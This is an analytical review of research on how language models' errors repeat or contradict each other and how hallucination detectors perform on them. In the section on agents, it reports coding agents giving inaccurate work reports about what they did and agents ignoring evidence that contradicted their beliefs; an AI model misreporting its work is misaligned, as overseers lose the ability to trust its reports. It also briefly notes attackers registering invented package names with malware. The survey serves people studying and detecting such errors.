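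Near misses in names and numbers are a different kind of failure, because the judge is clearly wrong. Ten of the 16 bad merges in Chejarla's audit joined distinct names, such as "bagpuss" and "casper" (characters from children's television and comics) or "kiwano" and "kiwi" (different fruits). An NLI model has to detect when a small change in the text completely changes the answer. The two protein variants in the sotorasib example, KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D, differ by a single letter.

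Numbers are easier to compare accurately, because software can do it without a language model. Chejarla's rule removes currency symbols and thousands separators and then allows a difference of about one part in a million, so "3,000" matches "3000" but 1998 doesn't match 1999. However, the rule doesn't account for rounding, so it would treat "3 million" and "3.02 million" as different even where a reader would see one estimate.

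The evidence that leaving out the question also causes errors is weaker than one might expect. In McCabe and colleagues' comparison, DeBERTa was given only the answers, while GPT-4o-mini was also given the question, yet DeBERTa's judgments matched the person's at least as often as GPT-4o-mini's did. Chejarla's version of DeBERTa was given the question and still merged kiwano with kiwi. The question helps a judge decide how much detail matters, but it doesn't make different names easier to tell apart. Putting it in front of both answers may even make them harder to tell apart, because the two texts are then mostly identical.

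Longer answers can also partly overlap. Suppose one biography of Noto gets his sport and birthplace wrong but his age right, and another gives the same wrong sport, the right birthplace and the wrong age. Neither implies the other, so a strict test counts them as different, but a lenient judge may count them as the same because they have so much in common. Only a claim-by-claim comparison would show that they share one error and that each has one the other lacks. Splitting the texts into claims can introduce more mistakes, however.

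### When both answers are false

If a question has only one right answer, a false merge, which treats two different answers as the same, must include at least one false answer. A false split, which treats two equivalent answers as different, can happen whether both are right or both are wrong. False splits can make a repeated error look like different errors, and false merges can make different errors look like a repeated one. Accuracy at telling hallucinations apart should therefore be measured on pairs in which both answers are false.

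None of the human checks described above reports that figure. McCabe and colleagues chose questions with many right answers, so two different answers, such as two pieces by Beethoven, were often both correct. *The Illusion of Progress* compares each answer with a reference meant to be true, so its pairs contain at most one false answer. The other checks mix all kinds of pairs.

These tests must have included many false pairs, though. Llama answered only 42.5% of Natural Questions items correctly in Lamb and colleagues' tests, and the eight models in Chejarla's study averaged 26% on NQ-Open. Lamb and colleagues' figures give a rough lower bound on how accurately DeBERTa sorts false answers. Suppose their 94% is the share of questions whose answers were all sorted correctly, and Llama's best answer was wrong on 58 of the 100 questions. Even if all six badly sorted questions were among those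 58, DeBERTa would have sorted the answers to the other 52 correctly, or about 90%. This bound depends on a guess about what the 94% measures, and some of the 58 questions would have had a few right answers among the ten. Still, it makes it unlikely that DeBERTa is far less accurate whenever the answers are short and false.

A model judging entailment may be influenced by whether the statements are true, even though entailment doesn't depend on their truth. "Noto is a professional baseball player" entails "Noto plays baseball" whether or not either is true. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023), McKenna and colleagues tested LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM on questions of this kind. The models were more likely to report an entailment that did not exist when their training data supported the second sentence, regardless of what the first sentence said.

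If a judge has this bias, its effect on two false answers depends on what the judge treats as true. For example, a judge that associates Noto with football may reject the inference from "a professional baseball player" to "baseball" because the conclusion conflicts with that association, and so classify two matching answers as different errors. A judge that makes the same mistake as the answers, and treats Noto as a baseball player, would not have this problem. A model comparing its own repeated errors could therefore do better than a judge with more accurate information, because it shares the mistake.

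Bidirectional entailment gives some protection against false merges. A judge model that already rates "Noto plays baseball" as true might wrongly accept that "tennis" entails "baseball", but the software also tests whether "baseball" entails "tennis", and the bias doesn't favour that conclusion. The judge would have to rate both sports as plausible to merge the two answers. SelfCheckGPT has less protection because it tests only one direction. If the judge already rates a sentence as true, it may mark that sentence as supported by a sample that doesn't support it.

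These are predictions based on a bias in older models, and McKenna and colleagues did not study pairs of sampled answers. Some designers already try to keep the judge from using its own knowledge in the comparison. Matta and colleagues instruct their judge, "Do not recompute or verify the answer yourself." They don't report how well the judge follows this instruction. In their main experiments, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters both wrote and judged the answers, so the judge probably shared many of the writer's factual errors.

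McCabe and colleagues come closest to comparing how a model judges its own answers with how it judges another model's, since GPT-4o-mini and DeBERTa sorted the same answers, all written by GPT-4o-mini. But the two judges also differ in size, training and whether they saw the question, so GPT-4o-mini's extra false splits can't be attributed to its having written the answers. A cleaner experiment would give two language models of similar ability the same prompt, have each sort its own false answers and the other's, and compare both models' sorting with a person's. Including true answers reworded in the same ways would show whether falsehood itself makes the comparison harder.

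## Do models notice when their own statements contradict each other?

In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) looked for contradictions by making a model state the same fact twice. In one example, ChatGPT wrote in a description of William T. Freeman, an MIT computer scientist, that he was born on 15 August 1955. A small program reduced that sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, and deleted the object, leaving "He; was born; _". The researchers then showed ChatGPT the start of its description and told it to write the next sentence to fill the gap. This time it wrote that Freeman was born in 1960.

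The gap keeps the second sentence on the same fact without revealing the first answer. Asking the model to rephrase the original sentence would have made it too likely to repeat 1955, and asking it to continue the description would have let it move on to another subject. A judge then read the start of the description and both sentences, explained whether the two sentences conflicted, and then answered yes or no. In this example the judge was ChatGPT again, and it correctly answered yes.

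The researchers repeated this for 360 descriptions of 30 subjects by four models, and labelled the pairs by hand. The second sentence contradicted the original for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, 15.7% of GPT-4's, 19.0% of Llama 2's and 22.9% of those from Vicuna, a small open model. The second sentences were not part of the original descriptions, so these rates measure how often a model changed its account of a fact when it wrote about that fact again. A finished text may contradict itself much less often.

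Four models then judged which of the pairs ChatGPT had written were contradictions. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were real contradictions, recall is the share of real contradictions that the judge flagged, and F1 combines the two into one score that is high only if both are high.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 82.1% | 86.5% |
| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 83.2% | 83.7% |
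| Llama 2 70B | 95.3% | 45.8% | 61.9% |
| Vicuna 13B | 90.0% | 25.1% | 39.3% |

This is one of the few direct tests of a model comparing its own errors, because ChatGPT was judging its own statements. It found about five in six of the contradictions in them. Its F1 was slightly lower on the other models' text (78.6% to 80.2%), but those models wrote different sentences, so the gap doesn't show that a model is better at judging its own text. The weaker judges mostly failed by missing contradictions, and seldom by reporting ones that weren't there. All four models are long out of date.

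### What a contradiction proves

If two claims contradict each other, at least one must be false, and we can know this without looking anything up. This is useful because Mündler and colleagues could not settle 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions with Wikipedia or a web search. However, the judge that detects contradictions makes mistakes. At 84% precision, about one in six of the pairs it flags do not contradict each other, so flagging them does not show that either claim is false.

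A contradiction also doesn't show which claim is wrong. Both of ChatGPT's dates for Freeman's birth were false, since he was born in 1957. Mündler and colleagues report that both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. (This is probably a percentage of the pairs they could check. They couldn't settle 35.2% of pairs, so if the 63.1% were a share of all pairs, almost none would be left with one true sentence.) If exactly one sentence was false in the rest, a sentence picked at random from a contradictory pair would be false about 82% of the time, so keeping the first version, or the one that sounds better, is a poor repair. The researchers instead had ChatGPT delete the disputed detail, so its sentence about Freeman's birth said only that he was born in the United States.

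The method can't catch an error that the model repeats. If ChatGPT had written 1955 both times, the judge would have found no conflict and the false date would have stayed. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Finding contradictions is also a different task from matching errors. "Noto plays baseball" and "Noto plays tennis" are different errors, but they don't contradict each other because a person can play two sports. A judge would correctly report no contradiction for this pair, and also for two wordings of the baseball claim, which are the same error.

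| Two false claims | Contradictory? | Same claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Noto plays baseball / Noto is a baseball player | No | Yes |
| Noto plays baseball / Noto plays tennis | No | No |
| Freeman was born in 1955 / Freeman was born in 1960 | Yes | No |

Two false claims that contradict each other are different errors, but two that don't may be the same error or different ones. Whether different errors contradict each other depends largely on the kind of fact. A person has only one year of birth, so two different wrong years always contradict each other, but two different wrong sports, employers or publications usually don't. A model could therefore detect every contradiction between its claims and still be unable to tell which of its errors are the same.

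### Searching a long text on request

Mündler and colleagues gave their judge two short sentences side by side, but in a long document, a model first has to find the two passages that conflict. Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025), in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, had experts plant inconsistencies in long technical documents and asked models to find them. GPT-5 did best, finding 64%. It also found inconsistencies that nobody had planted. Of its 196 suggestions on 50 research papers, Lovering and colleagues judged 136 to be real problems that the papers' authors had missed.

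The distance between contradictory passages may matter less than whether the model treats them as two things to compare. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) tested models on sets of documents like those a search step supplies to a chatbot. The models detected conflicts between two documents most easily and generally had the most trouble with conflicts inside a single document, where accuracy ranged from 0.6% to 45.6% depending on the model and the prompt. Most models did as well or slightly better when the conflicting documents were far apart in the set.

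A claim taken out of a conversation can lose its meaning. *VISTA* (2025) describes a checker that splits each turn of a dialogue into claims and keeps a list of those it has verified. The researchers tested it on dialogues in which a model had written a turn that contradicted an earlier one. Adding the full dialogue to the checker's input raised F1 by 9.3 points with GPT-4o as the judge and by 61.2 points with GPT-5. Most of the gain came from catching contradictions that the checker had missed without the dialogue. GPT-5 evidently did poorly without it more because it lacked context than because it couldn't recognize a contradiction.

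Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied contradictions that models introduce into their own long texts in *Lost in Stories*. They gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An invented character has no true age or birthplace, so an error about either can only be a conflict with the rest of the story. A checker built on OpenAI's o4-mini extracted suspicious passages, compared them in pairs and quoted the evidence for each contradiction. It found an average of 0.09 contradictions per story by GPT-5 with reasoning and 0.37 per story by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models' stories were about 9,000 words long. When a contradiction involved a date or time, the conflicting passages were on average 30% of the story's length apart, or about 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story.

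These rates are probably too low. Li and colleagues tested the checker on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, and it had a precision of 88% and a recall of 55%. If it does equally well on natural errors, the true number of contradictions is about 1.6 times the number it flags. Two professional novelists did much worse on the same stories, with an F1 of 0.28 against the checker's 0.68. But they earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 within two days, so a careful reader might well do better than they did.

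Li and colleagues also measured how uncertain two Qwen models were about each next token (their entropy). It was 12% and 19% higher in the contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole. The researchers conclude that a model "does not err unknowingly", but this goes further than the evidence. They compared the contradictory passages with the whole text, not with correct statements of the same kind, and names, dates and numbers are harder to predict than ordinary prose even when they are right.

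### Noticing without being asked

All of these judges were told to look for conflicts. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 12 models without such instructions. They planted two sentences in a collection of news articles, one naming John Delcroft as the original singer of an invented band and the other naming John Ashwren. Then they asked the models who the singer was and told them to answer with only the full name. GPT-5.2 never gave both names in 2,400 queries when the articles ran to about 1,000 words, and did so in 13 of 2,400 when they ran to 25,000. None of the other models gave both names in more than about 1% of queries.

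An instruction to give one name discourages a model from mentioning two, so the researchers repeated part of the experiment without it. On the short collections, including those in a single language, GPT-5.2 had given both names in 2 of 3,000 queries. Without the instruction, it gave both in 1,113, or 37%. The instruction therefore explains some of its earlier failures to mention the conflict. In the other 63%, it still named a single singer. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, gave both names in 12% of queries on short collections and 0.4% on long ones.

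A model may detect a conflict without reporting it. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 texts with conflicting content. They found signs of the conflicts in the models' internal activity, even though the models often handled them badly.

Östling and Kurfalı ran the reasoning models at their lowest effort setting, and more reasoning might change the result considerably. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), models received a set of contradictory statements about where invented places lay. The prompt asked them to work out how two of the places were related or to point out that the statements were inconsistent, which hinted at a conflict but didn't tell them to search for one. GPT-4o pointed out the inconsistency in 15% of 380 cases. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini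 did so in 91%, o4-mini in 99% and DeepSeek-R1 in only 58%. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports a similar divide among open models given chains of premises that had become inconsistent. Among the models without reasoning training, five smaller ones scored zero and two larger ones failed almost completely, apparently because they just completed the chain. The reasoning models did better but were still unreliable.

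The researchers supplied the conflicting statements in these tests. When one of the statements is the model's own earlier answer, the model may also tend to stick to it. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about a video while clues arrived one turn at a time. When a new clue ruled out the answer a model had just given, fourteen open models repeated that answer in 29% to 65% of cases, and four leading commercial models did so in 15% to 29%. The commercial models switched to an answer that fitted all the clues in only 39% to 62% of cases, so some of their new answers still conflicted with the clues. Telling one of the open models to ignore its earlier answers didn't help, and its accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.7%. Some of the repetition may come from misreading the video or the clue, and the repetition rates don't separate this from a failure to notice the conflict.

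Models also change their answers without any sign of it. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) spread the options of medical questions over several turns. Many of the 17 models they tested gave up a correct option when a later turn introduced a wrong one. *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (2025) followed models with web search through 1,180 conversations. GPT-4o-mini's average confidence stayed above 85% even when it switched sides within a conversation, so a user could not have detected the contradiction from its confidence.

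A model can contradict itself within a single reply. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, tested eight models as travel assistants. In one reply, a model recommended a train as the last to arrive before sunset, but gave 9:20 pm for sunset and 9:27 pm for the arrival. They also found replies that open with one answer and reach a different one in the explanation, usually without acknowledging the change. They base this on reading the replies and don't report how often it happens.

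### Agents and their own records

When a model works as an agent, using files and tools over many steps, it leaves a record that anyone can use to check its statements. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked what agents told software developers against those records. One agent created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14. Only when the user asked how the number could have jumped so far did the agent list the directory, count ten files and correct the figure.

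This case comes from a collection that the researchers built from reports whose errors the agent later admitted, so it can't show how often a challenge works. To better estimate how common the problem is, they sampled 435 other reports and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. They then gave GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, the reports and records and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" It found 60% of the unfaithful claims, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Adding a checklist of typical discrepancies, such as crediting work to the wrong version of a file, raised these figures to 87% and 91%.

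Noticing a conflict doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed. In 60 of these runs, no agent acted on that evidence. No agent mentioned it in 41 of the 60, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. Claude assigned these labels, and the researchers checked them against human labels only for where each error began, so the split between 41 and 19 is less certain than it looks. The sample also excludes any run in which an agent spotted the conflict, fixed the mistake and finished the task.

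## Does a model repeat the same error when asked again?

A check for contradictions between answers misses any error that the model repeats. How often a model repeats an error depends on what changes between tries. Sometimes only the random sampling changes, but the order of items in the prompt, the wording of the question, or the model itself can change too. A model may make the same error in ten random samples but not when the question is reworded.

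### Ten draws from the same prompt

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, varied only the random draw, sampling ten answers at temperature 1 to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one cluster. That figure includes repeated correct answers as well as repeated errors. On a sample of 50 questions, the share with a single cluster fell from 62% at temperature 0.3 to 38% at 1.5.

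Much of this sameness seems to come from post-training. A base model has only learned to continue text, and an instruct model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and write answers that people prefer. On the first 200 TruthfulQA questions, all ten answers fell into a single cluster for 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the instruct version. The ten answers formed 9.3 clusters on average with the base version and 3.6 with the instruct version.

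Other models showed far less of this. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave a single cluster on 5.5% of the same questions and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 1.0%, no more than Qwen's base model. Liu also followed two models through the stages of post-training. In one, built on Mistral-7B, the share of single-cluster questions rose from 0% to 1.5% after training on example answers, and to 4.0% after direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The other, Tulu 3, ended at 0.5%. Liu attributes the effect to DPO and concludes that training on examples contributed little. But 1.5% and 4.0% are three and eight questions out of 200, and the average number of clusters fell by about as much in the first stage (0.65) as in the second (0.62), so both stages probably contribute.

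All of these rates depend on a crude comparison. Liu merged two answers if they shared at least 40% of their pairs of adjacent characters. By that rule, "He was born in 1955" and "He was born in 1960" are the same answer, since they share 15 of 19 pairs. Two long answers with the same meaning, however, may overlap so little that they count as different. When Liu raised the limit on answer length from 40 tokens to 200, the single-cluster rate on 50 questions fell from 32% to 8%. Embeddings put all ten answers together on 79% of the 790 questions, while three versions of DeBERTa did so on only 6% to 9% of the 200-question subset. The gap between Qwen's base and instruct versions is probably real, though part of it may be style, since a base model isn't trained to phrase its answers uniformly. The 40% rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often a model repeats a claim.

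When all ten answers are in one cluster, semantic entropy is zero, so its AUROC on those questions is exactly 0.5. Sampling more answers helps only if at least one belongs to a different cluster.

Liu's alternative is token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token while it writes a single answer. It can differ between two questions even when all the samples for each question agree. Suppose a model gives a wrong year a 97% probability on one question and the right year a 99.9% probability on another. Ten samples will all agree 74% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so sampling usually won't distinguish the two questions. The entropy at the year is 0.135 nats in the first case and 0.008 in the second, and one answer is enough to measure it.

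On the single-cluster questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603, only slightly better than chance. A small Llama model labeled which answers were correct. Token entropy also rises when a model splits probability between two phrasings of the same claim, which may partly explain the low score.

Liu argues that post-training reduces variety between answers more than uncertainty within them, and cites the Mistral chain, where token entropy fell to 66% of its original value. But the semantic entropy of the samples in that chain fell only to 87%. These percentages don't support the argument, although they aren't quite comparable, because the base model's semantic entropy was already close to the maximum for ten samples.

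### The same question in a different order

Ganesh and colleagues removed the random draw by taking the option each model rated most probable, after correcting for length. They tested 16 models, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks. Because the options were fixed, nobody had to judge whether two wrong answers meant the same thing. The researchers then repeated the test after changing the prompt in ways that should not matter.

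They measure ambiguity, the share of questions in a set for which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different choices. They also measure self-consistency, the probability that two randomly picked versions of the prompt lead to the same choice on a single question. They call a question prompt-agnostic, or stable, if its self-consistency is at least 0.8, and treat the answers to the rest as random, even where the usual prompt produces the right answer.

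With 20 versions, a question meets the threshold if two answers differ from the rest, but not if three do. A split of 18 to 2 gives 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²), and 17 to 3 gives about 0.75. One differing answer is enough for a question to count towards ambiguity, so a question can be both ambiguous and stable. The researchers also tried thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9, which moved questions between categories but did not change their main conclusions.

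| Question set | What changed | Versions | Ambiguity across the 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Order of six worked examples | 50 | 14–23% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Wording, by automatic paraphrase | 10 | 37–48% |
| Med-HALT | Order of the answer options | 20 | 31–70% |

On Med-HALT, 10 of the 16 models changed their choice on more than half of the questions, but total accuracy barely changed. Its standard deviation across versions was below one percentage point for 14 of the 16 models. A model that always picks the first of five options will be right about a fifth of the time in any order, even though most shuffles will change its answer. Some of the instability may therefore come from a preference for certain positions.

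Models with similar accuracy can also err quite differently. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both answered about 35% of Med-HALT questions correctly, but Llama2 changed its choice on 61% of the questions and Llama3 on 31%.

Errors on TruthfulQA were mostly stable. Llama3-8B-Instruct kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. The unstable answers on Med-HALT were mostly numbers. When asked for the minimum number of lobes that form a permanent tooth, the same model chose 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on the order of the options. Plausibly, a model repeats one particular error when the error comes from a well-known story, but varies between several candidates when it has only half-learned a number. The comparison is imperfect because shuffling the worked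 examples, as on TruthfulQA, may disturb a model less than shuffling the options, as on Med-HALT. However, answers on TruthfulQA had more chances to change, with 50 versions compared with 20 on Med-HALT.

A model that repeats its answers hasn't necessarily learned anything. On FEVER, a set of claims to label true or false, Bloom-7.1B changed its answer on 0.6% of the claims and was right on 50%, probably because it gave nearly all of them the same label. On another true-or-false set, it was also right about half the time but changed its answer on every question.

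The researchers also tested whether four hallucination detectors score right answers differently from wrong ones, and stable answers differently from unstable ones. The detectors were perplexity, entropy over the options, a score based on the model's internal representations, and the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. For each model, they averaged a detector's scores over each group of answers, then checked whether the two averages in each comparison differed systematically across the 16 models. They made both comparisons with each detector on three question sets, for 12 tests of each kind. Scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 tests, and between right and wrong answers in 6.

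Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the detectors track consistency, not correctness. The TruthfulQA results support this, since none of the four detectors separated right answers from wrong ones. But the detectors did separate them in six of the eight tests on the other two datasets, so the conclusion is too broad. This may be only because unstable answers are wrong more often on those datasets. The tests compare averages, so they don't show how well a detector would sort individual answers. All 16 models date from 2024 or earlier.

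### Rewording the question

Rewording a question changes it more than shuffling does, and can expose an error that ten samples repeat. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 3691, which is a prime number. When asked "Is 3691 a prime number?", a model answered no three times, though it gave the divisors as 7 and 13 twice and as 7 and 19 once. When asked "Is the number 3691 prime?", it answered yes.

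Their method turns this into a score:

1. A model writes ten rewordings of the question, and discards any that it judges to differ in meaning from the original.
2. The model under test answers each rewording.
3. A judge compares each new question and answer, taken together, with the original question and answer. The score is the share of pairs that don't match.

The judge needs to see the questions because answers that agree can look like opposites. For example, answering "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with answering "yes" to "Does 3691 have a divisor other than 1 and itself?"

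With GPT-3.5 on questions about prime numbers, rewording the question gave an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.659 for plain resampling. This result overstates the benefit of rewording because every number in the set was prime and the researchers wrote the false answers themselves, so a model that answered yes to every reworded question would get a perfect score without doing any arithmetic. Their test on HotpotQA, a set of open questions, is fairer because they used answers that GPT-3.5 had generated and marked them by hand. On that test, rewording raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.813.

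The method does not help with an error, such as a misconception, that the model repeats however the question is worded. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by also asking a second model the questions.

A changed answer doesn't prove that the original was wrong. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points on multiple-choice science questions. Paraphrasing corrected some wrong answers but also led the models to change some correct ones to wrong ones.

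If a system looks up documents before it answers, the wording also affects what it finds. Ganesh and colleagues tested Llama3-8B-Instruct on a passage about a bar owner named Tarracino, and the model mostly chose a continuation in which he retired in 1992 instead of 1989, the correct year. When they added a search step, the search found a document with the right year for only some paraphrases of the passage, and the model corrected itself only for those. Self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45, which was an improvement because the model had mostly been repeating the wrong year.

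### The same invention in many answers

A model that writes code may repeatedly tell users to install a software package that doesn't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues studied such invented packages in 16 models. The strictest standard of sameness, identical wording, is the right one here because installation software looks up the exact name. This standard also matters to attackers, who can register a name that models keep inventing and fill the package with malicious code.

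Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the public registries. Each model invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages it mentioned, close to the 5.2% average for commercial models in the earlier study. Churilov first reported 127 names that all five models had invented, but later cut the list to 104. Most of the deleted names were correct, because a program can load a package under a different name from the one used to install it.

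Each model answered each prompt only once, so these data can't show how often a model repeats an invented name when given the same prompt again. They do show that invented names recur across different prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 605 names, and about 935 of its roughly 40,000 answers contained at least one. Each name can appear for the first time in only one answer, so in at least 330 of those answers, every invented name also appeared in Haiku's answer to another prompt.

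A small group of names accounts for much of the repetition. The five models invented 2,282 package names and mentioned them 6,363 times. The 104 names common to all five models make up less than 5% of the names but 42% of the mentions. They average 26 mentions each, compared with fewer than two for the rest. About half of the 104 are a single edit away from the name of a real package. An attacker would do best to register names like these, although few people seem to have tried so far. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

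Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly invented different names, even though both come from the same developer. Only 17.6% of the names invented by either model were invented by both. Churilov takes this to suggest that the two models make different errors. That may be right, but two runs of Haiku alone would not produce identical lists either. Without a second run of the same model, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from random sampling.

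## Does knowing that an answer repeats help to catch a false one?

Suppose a model gives the false answer "baseball" in all ten samples when asked for Masahito Noto's sport, and the true answer "Paris" in all ten when asked for the capital of France. A judge that compares meanings perfectly will correctly put each set of answers into one cluster, so its output is the same for both. Agreement therefore can't prove that an answer is true, and it makes truth more likely only if the model repeats its right answers more often than its wrong ones.

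A hypothetical model answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, with several samples for each question. The samples all agree for 60 of the 70 right answers and 12 of the 30 wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples agree | 60 | 12 | 17% |
| Samples differ | 10 | 18 | 64% |
| All questions | 70 | 30 | 30% |

Accepting only unanimous answers lowers the error rate from 30% to 17%. Disagreement is more informative, since nearly two-thirds of the answers that vary are wrong. A better judge of whether answers match wouldn't remove the 12 unanimous errors, because those answers do match.

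One in six is a realistic error rate for unanimous answers. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports results for questions where all of a model's samples fell into one cluster. On English trivia, 14% of these unanimous answers were wrong for ERNIE-21B-A3B and 25% for Qwen3-8B. On a set of Chinese factual questions, 23% and 44% were wrong. Semantic entropy can't separate the wrong answers from the right ones here, because it is zero for all of these questions. The researchers' own score uses logits, the raw numbers that a model computes before they are turned into probabilities. It reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, better than the 0.5 expected from chance, but the researchers concede that training doesn't fix the scale of logits.

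### One detector, two scores

The hypothetical model also shows how a detector can look good overall and still fail on repeated errors. Suppose a detector flags a question whenever the samples differ. Its AUROC is 0.73 over all 30 errors, 0.93 over the 18 varying errors, and 0.43 over the 12 repeated errors. It does well on the varying errors because it flags all of them and only 10 of the 70 right answers. It never flags a repeated error, so each one ties with the 60 unanimous right answers and ranks below the other 10. A tie counts as half a success, so the AUROC for repeated errors is half of 60/70, or 0.43.

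Tan and colleagues made this comparison with real models, testing Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 12B and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. An error counted as repeated only if all 16 answers matched. For each model and question set, they built one test set with repeated errors and another with the same number of varying errors. Each test set also included an equal number of right answers. Llama 3.1 70B marked the answers, and a manual check of 300 marks found one disagreement. The researchers left out refusals, so a model that kept saying "I don't know" did not count as repeating an error.

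They tested four kinds of detector: semantic entropy, P(True), the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations while it processes the answer. They trained each probe on one question set and tested it on the other. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Detector | Repeated errors | Varying errors | Average drop |
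|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.42 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 | 0.19 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.12 |
| Probe | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.14 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.09 |

Semantic entropy has by far the largest drop, but most of it follows from how repeated errors are defined. The researchers selected these errors for having no spread, then tested a detector that measures spread. If every repeated error has an entropy of zero, the AUROC is half the share of right answers that are unanimous, as in the hypothetical case. It can't go above 0.5, and it falls as right answers become more varied. (Two of the eight figures are slightly above 0.5, perhaps because the researchers drew separate samples to compute the entropy.) Mistral's score of 0.36 on science questions probably means that about a quarter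 of its right answers varied. It doesn't show that Mistral has a special problem with science questions.

Some of the drop for token probability also follows from the definition. If a model gives an answer 80% of the time, all 15 samples will contain it only about 4% of the time. If it gives the answer 99% of the time, they will all contain it about 86% of the time. Requiring all the samples to agree therefore selects errors to which the model assigns a high probability, which a probability-based detector will miss.

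P(True) and the probe are the informative tests, since neither depends on how the samples spread. Both did worse on repeated errors, by 0.12 and 0.14 on average, but stayed above chance in all eight combinations. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the probe's drop, because the probes tested on repeated errors had also been trained on repeated errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues that uncertainty signals from within one model are blind to confident errors "by construction", and that even a well-calibrated model can't detect its own errors by introspection. This is right about semantic entropy but too strong as a general rule, because P(True) comes from the same model that made the error and still reached 0.75 on the repeated errors of two models.

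The last row of the table adds a second model, which takes the first model's answer as input. A second probe is trained on its activations, and the final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, a probe trained on the same question set scored 0.825 on repeated errors. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised this to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave the first model's probe no weight, so some of the gain may come simply from the second model's greater knowledge.

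Tan and colleagues noticed that different models often repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. The larger model probably answered many of the other questions correctly, so this figure doesn't show how often two equally capable models would give the same false answer.

Repeated errors also seem to make up a larger share of all errors as models grow. Across nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of varying errors fell sharply with size, while the number of repeated errors stayed about level or rose slightly. These totals don't show whether the repeated errors occur on the same questions from model to model. Larger models may fix some repeated errors and settle on a single wrong answer to questions where smaller models guessed. The judge could also account for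 part of the trend. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, and a single false split makes a repeated error count as a varying one. If larger models word their answers more uniformly, the judge will make fewer false splits, and more errors will count as repeated.

### Taking the circularity out

Darshan and colleagues found a similar gap with a looser definition, which counts an error as repeated if it appears in a majority of three samples. They tested LLaDA, Dream, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA. A detector based on disagreement between the samples had an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 on varying ones. The gap was between 0.35 and 0.46 for every combination of model and dataset.

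The researchers warn against taking this gap at face value, because the score used to sort the errors into two groups is almost the same measurement as the score used to detect them. The two have an absolute correlation of 0.94 to 1.00. So they kept the groups fixed and measured the spread of the answers in other ways. The gap shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29 when they used the overlap of content words across the full responses, and to between 0.08 and 0.26 when they used the distance between embeddings. It remained positive for all 12 combinations of model and question set.

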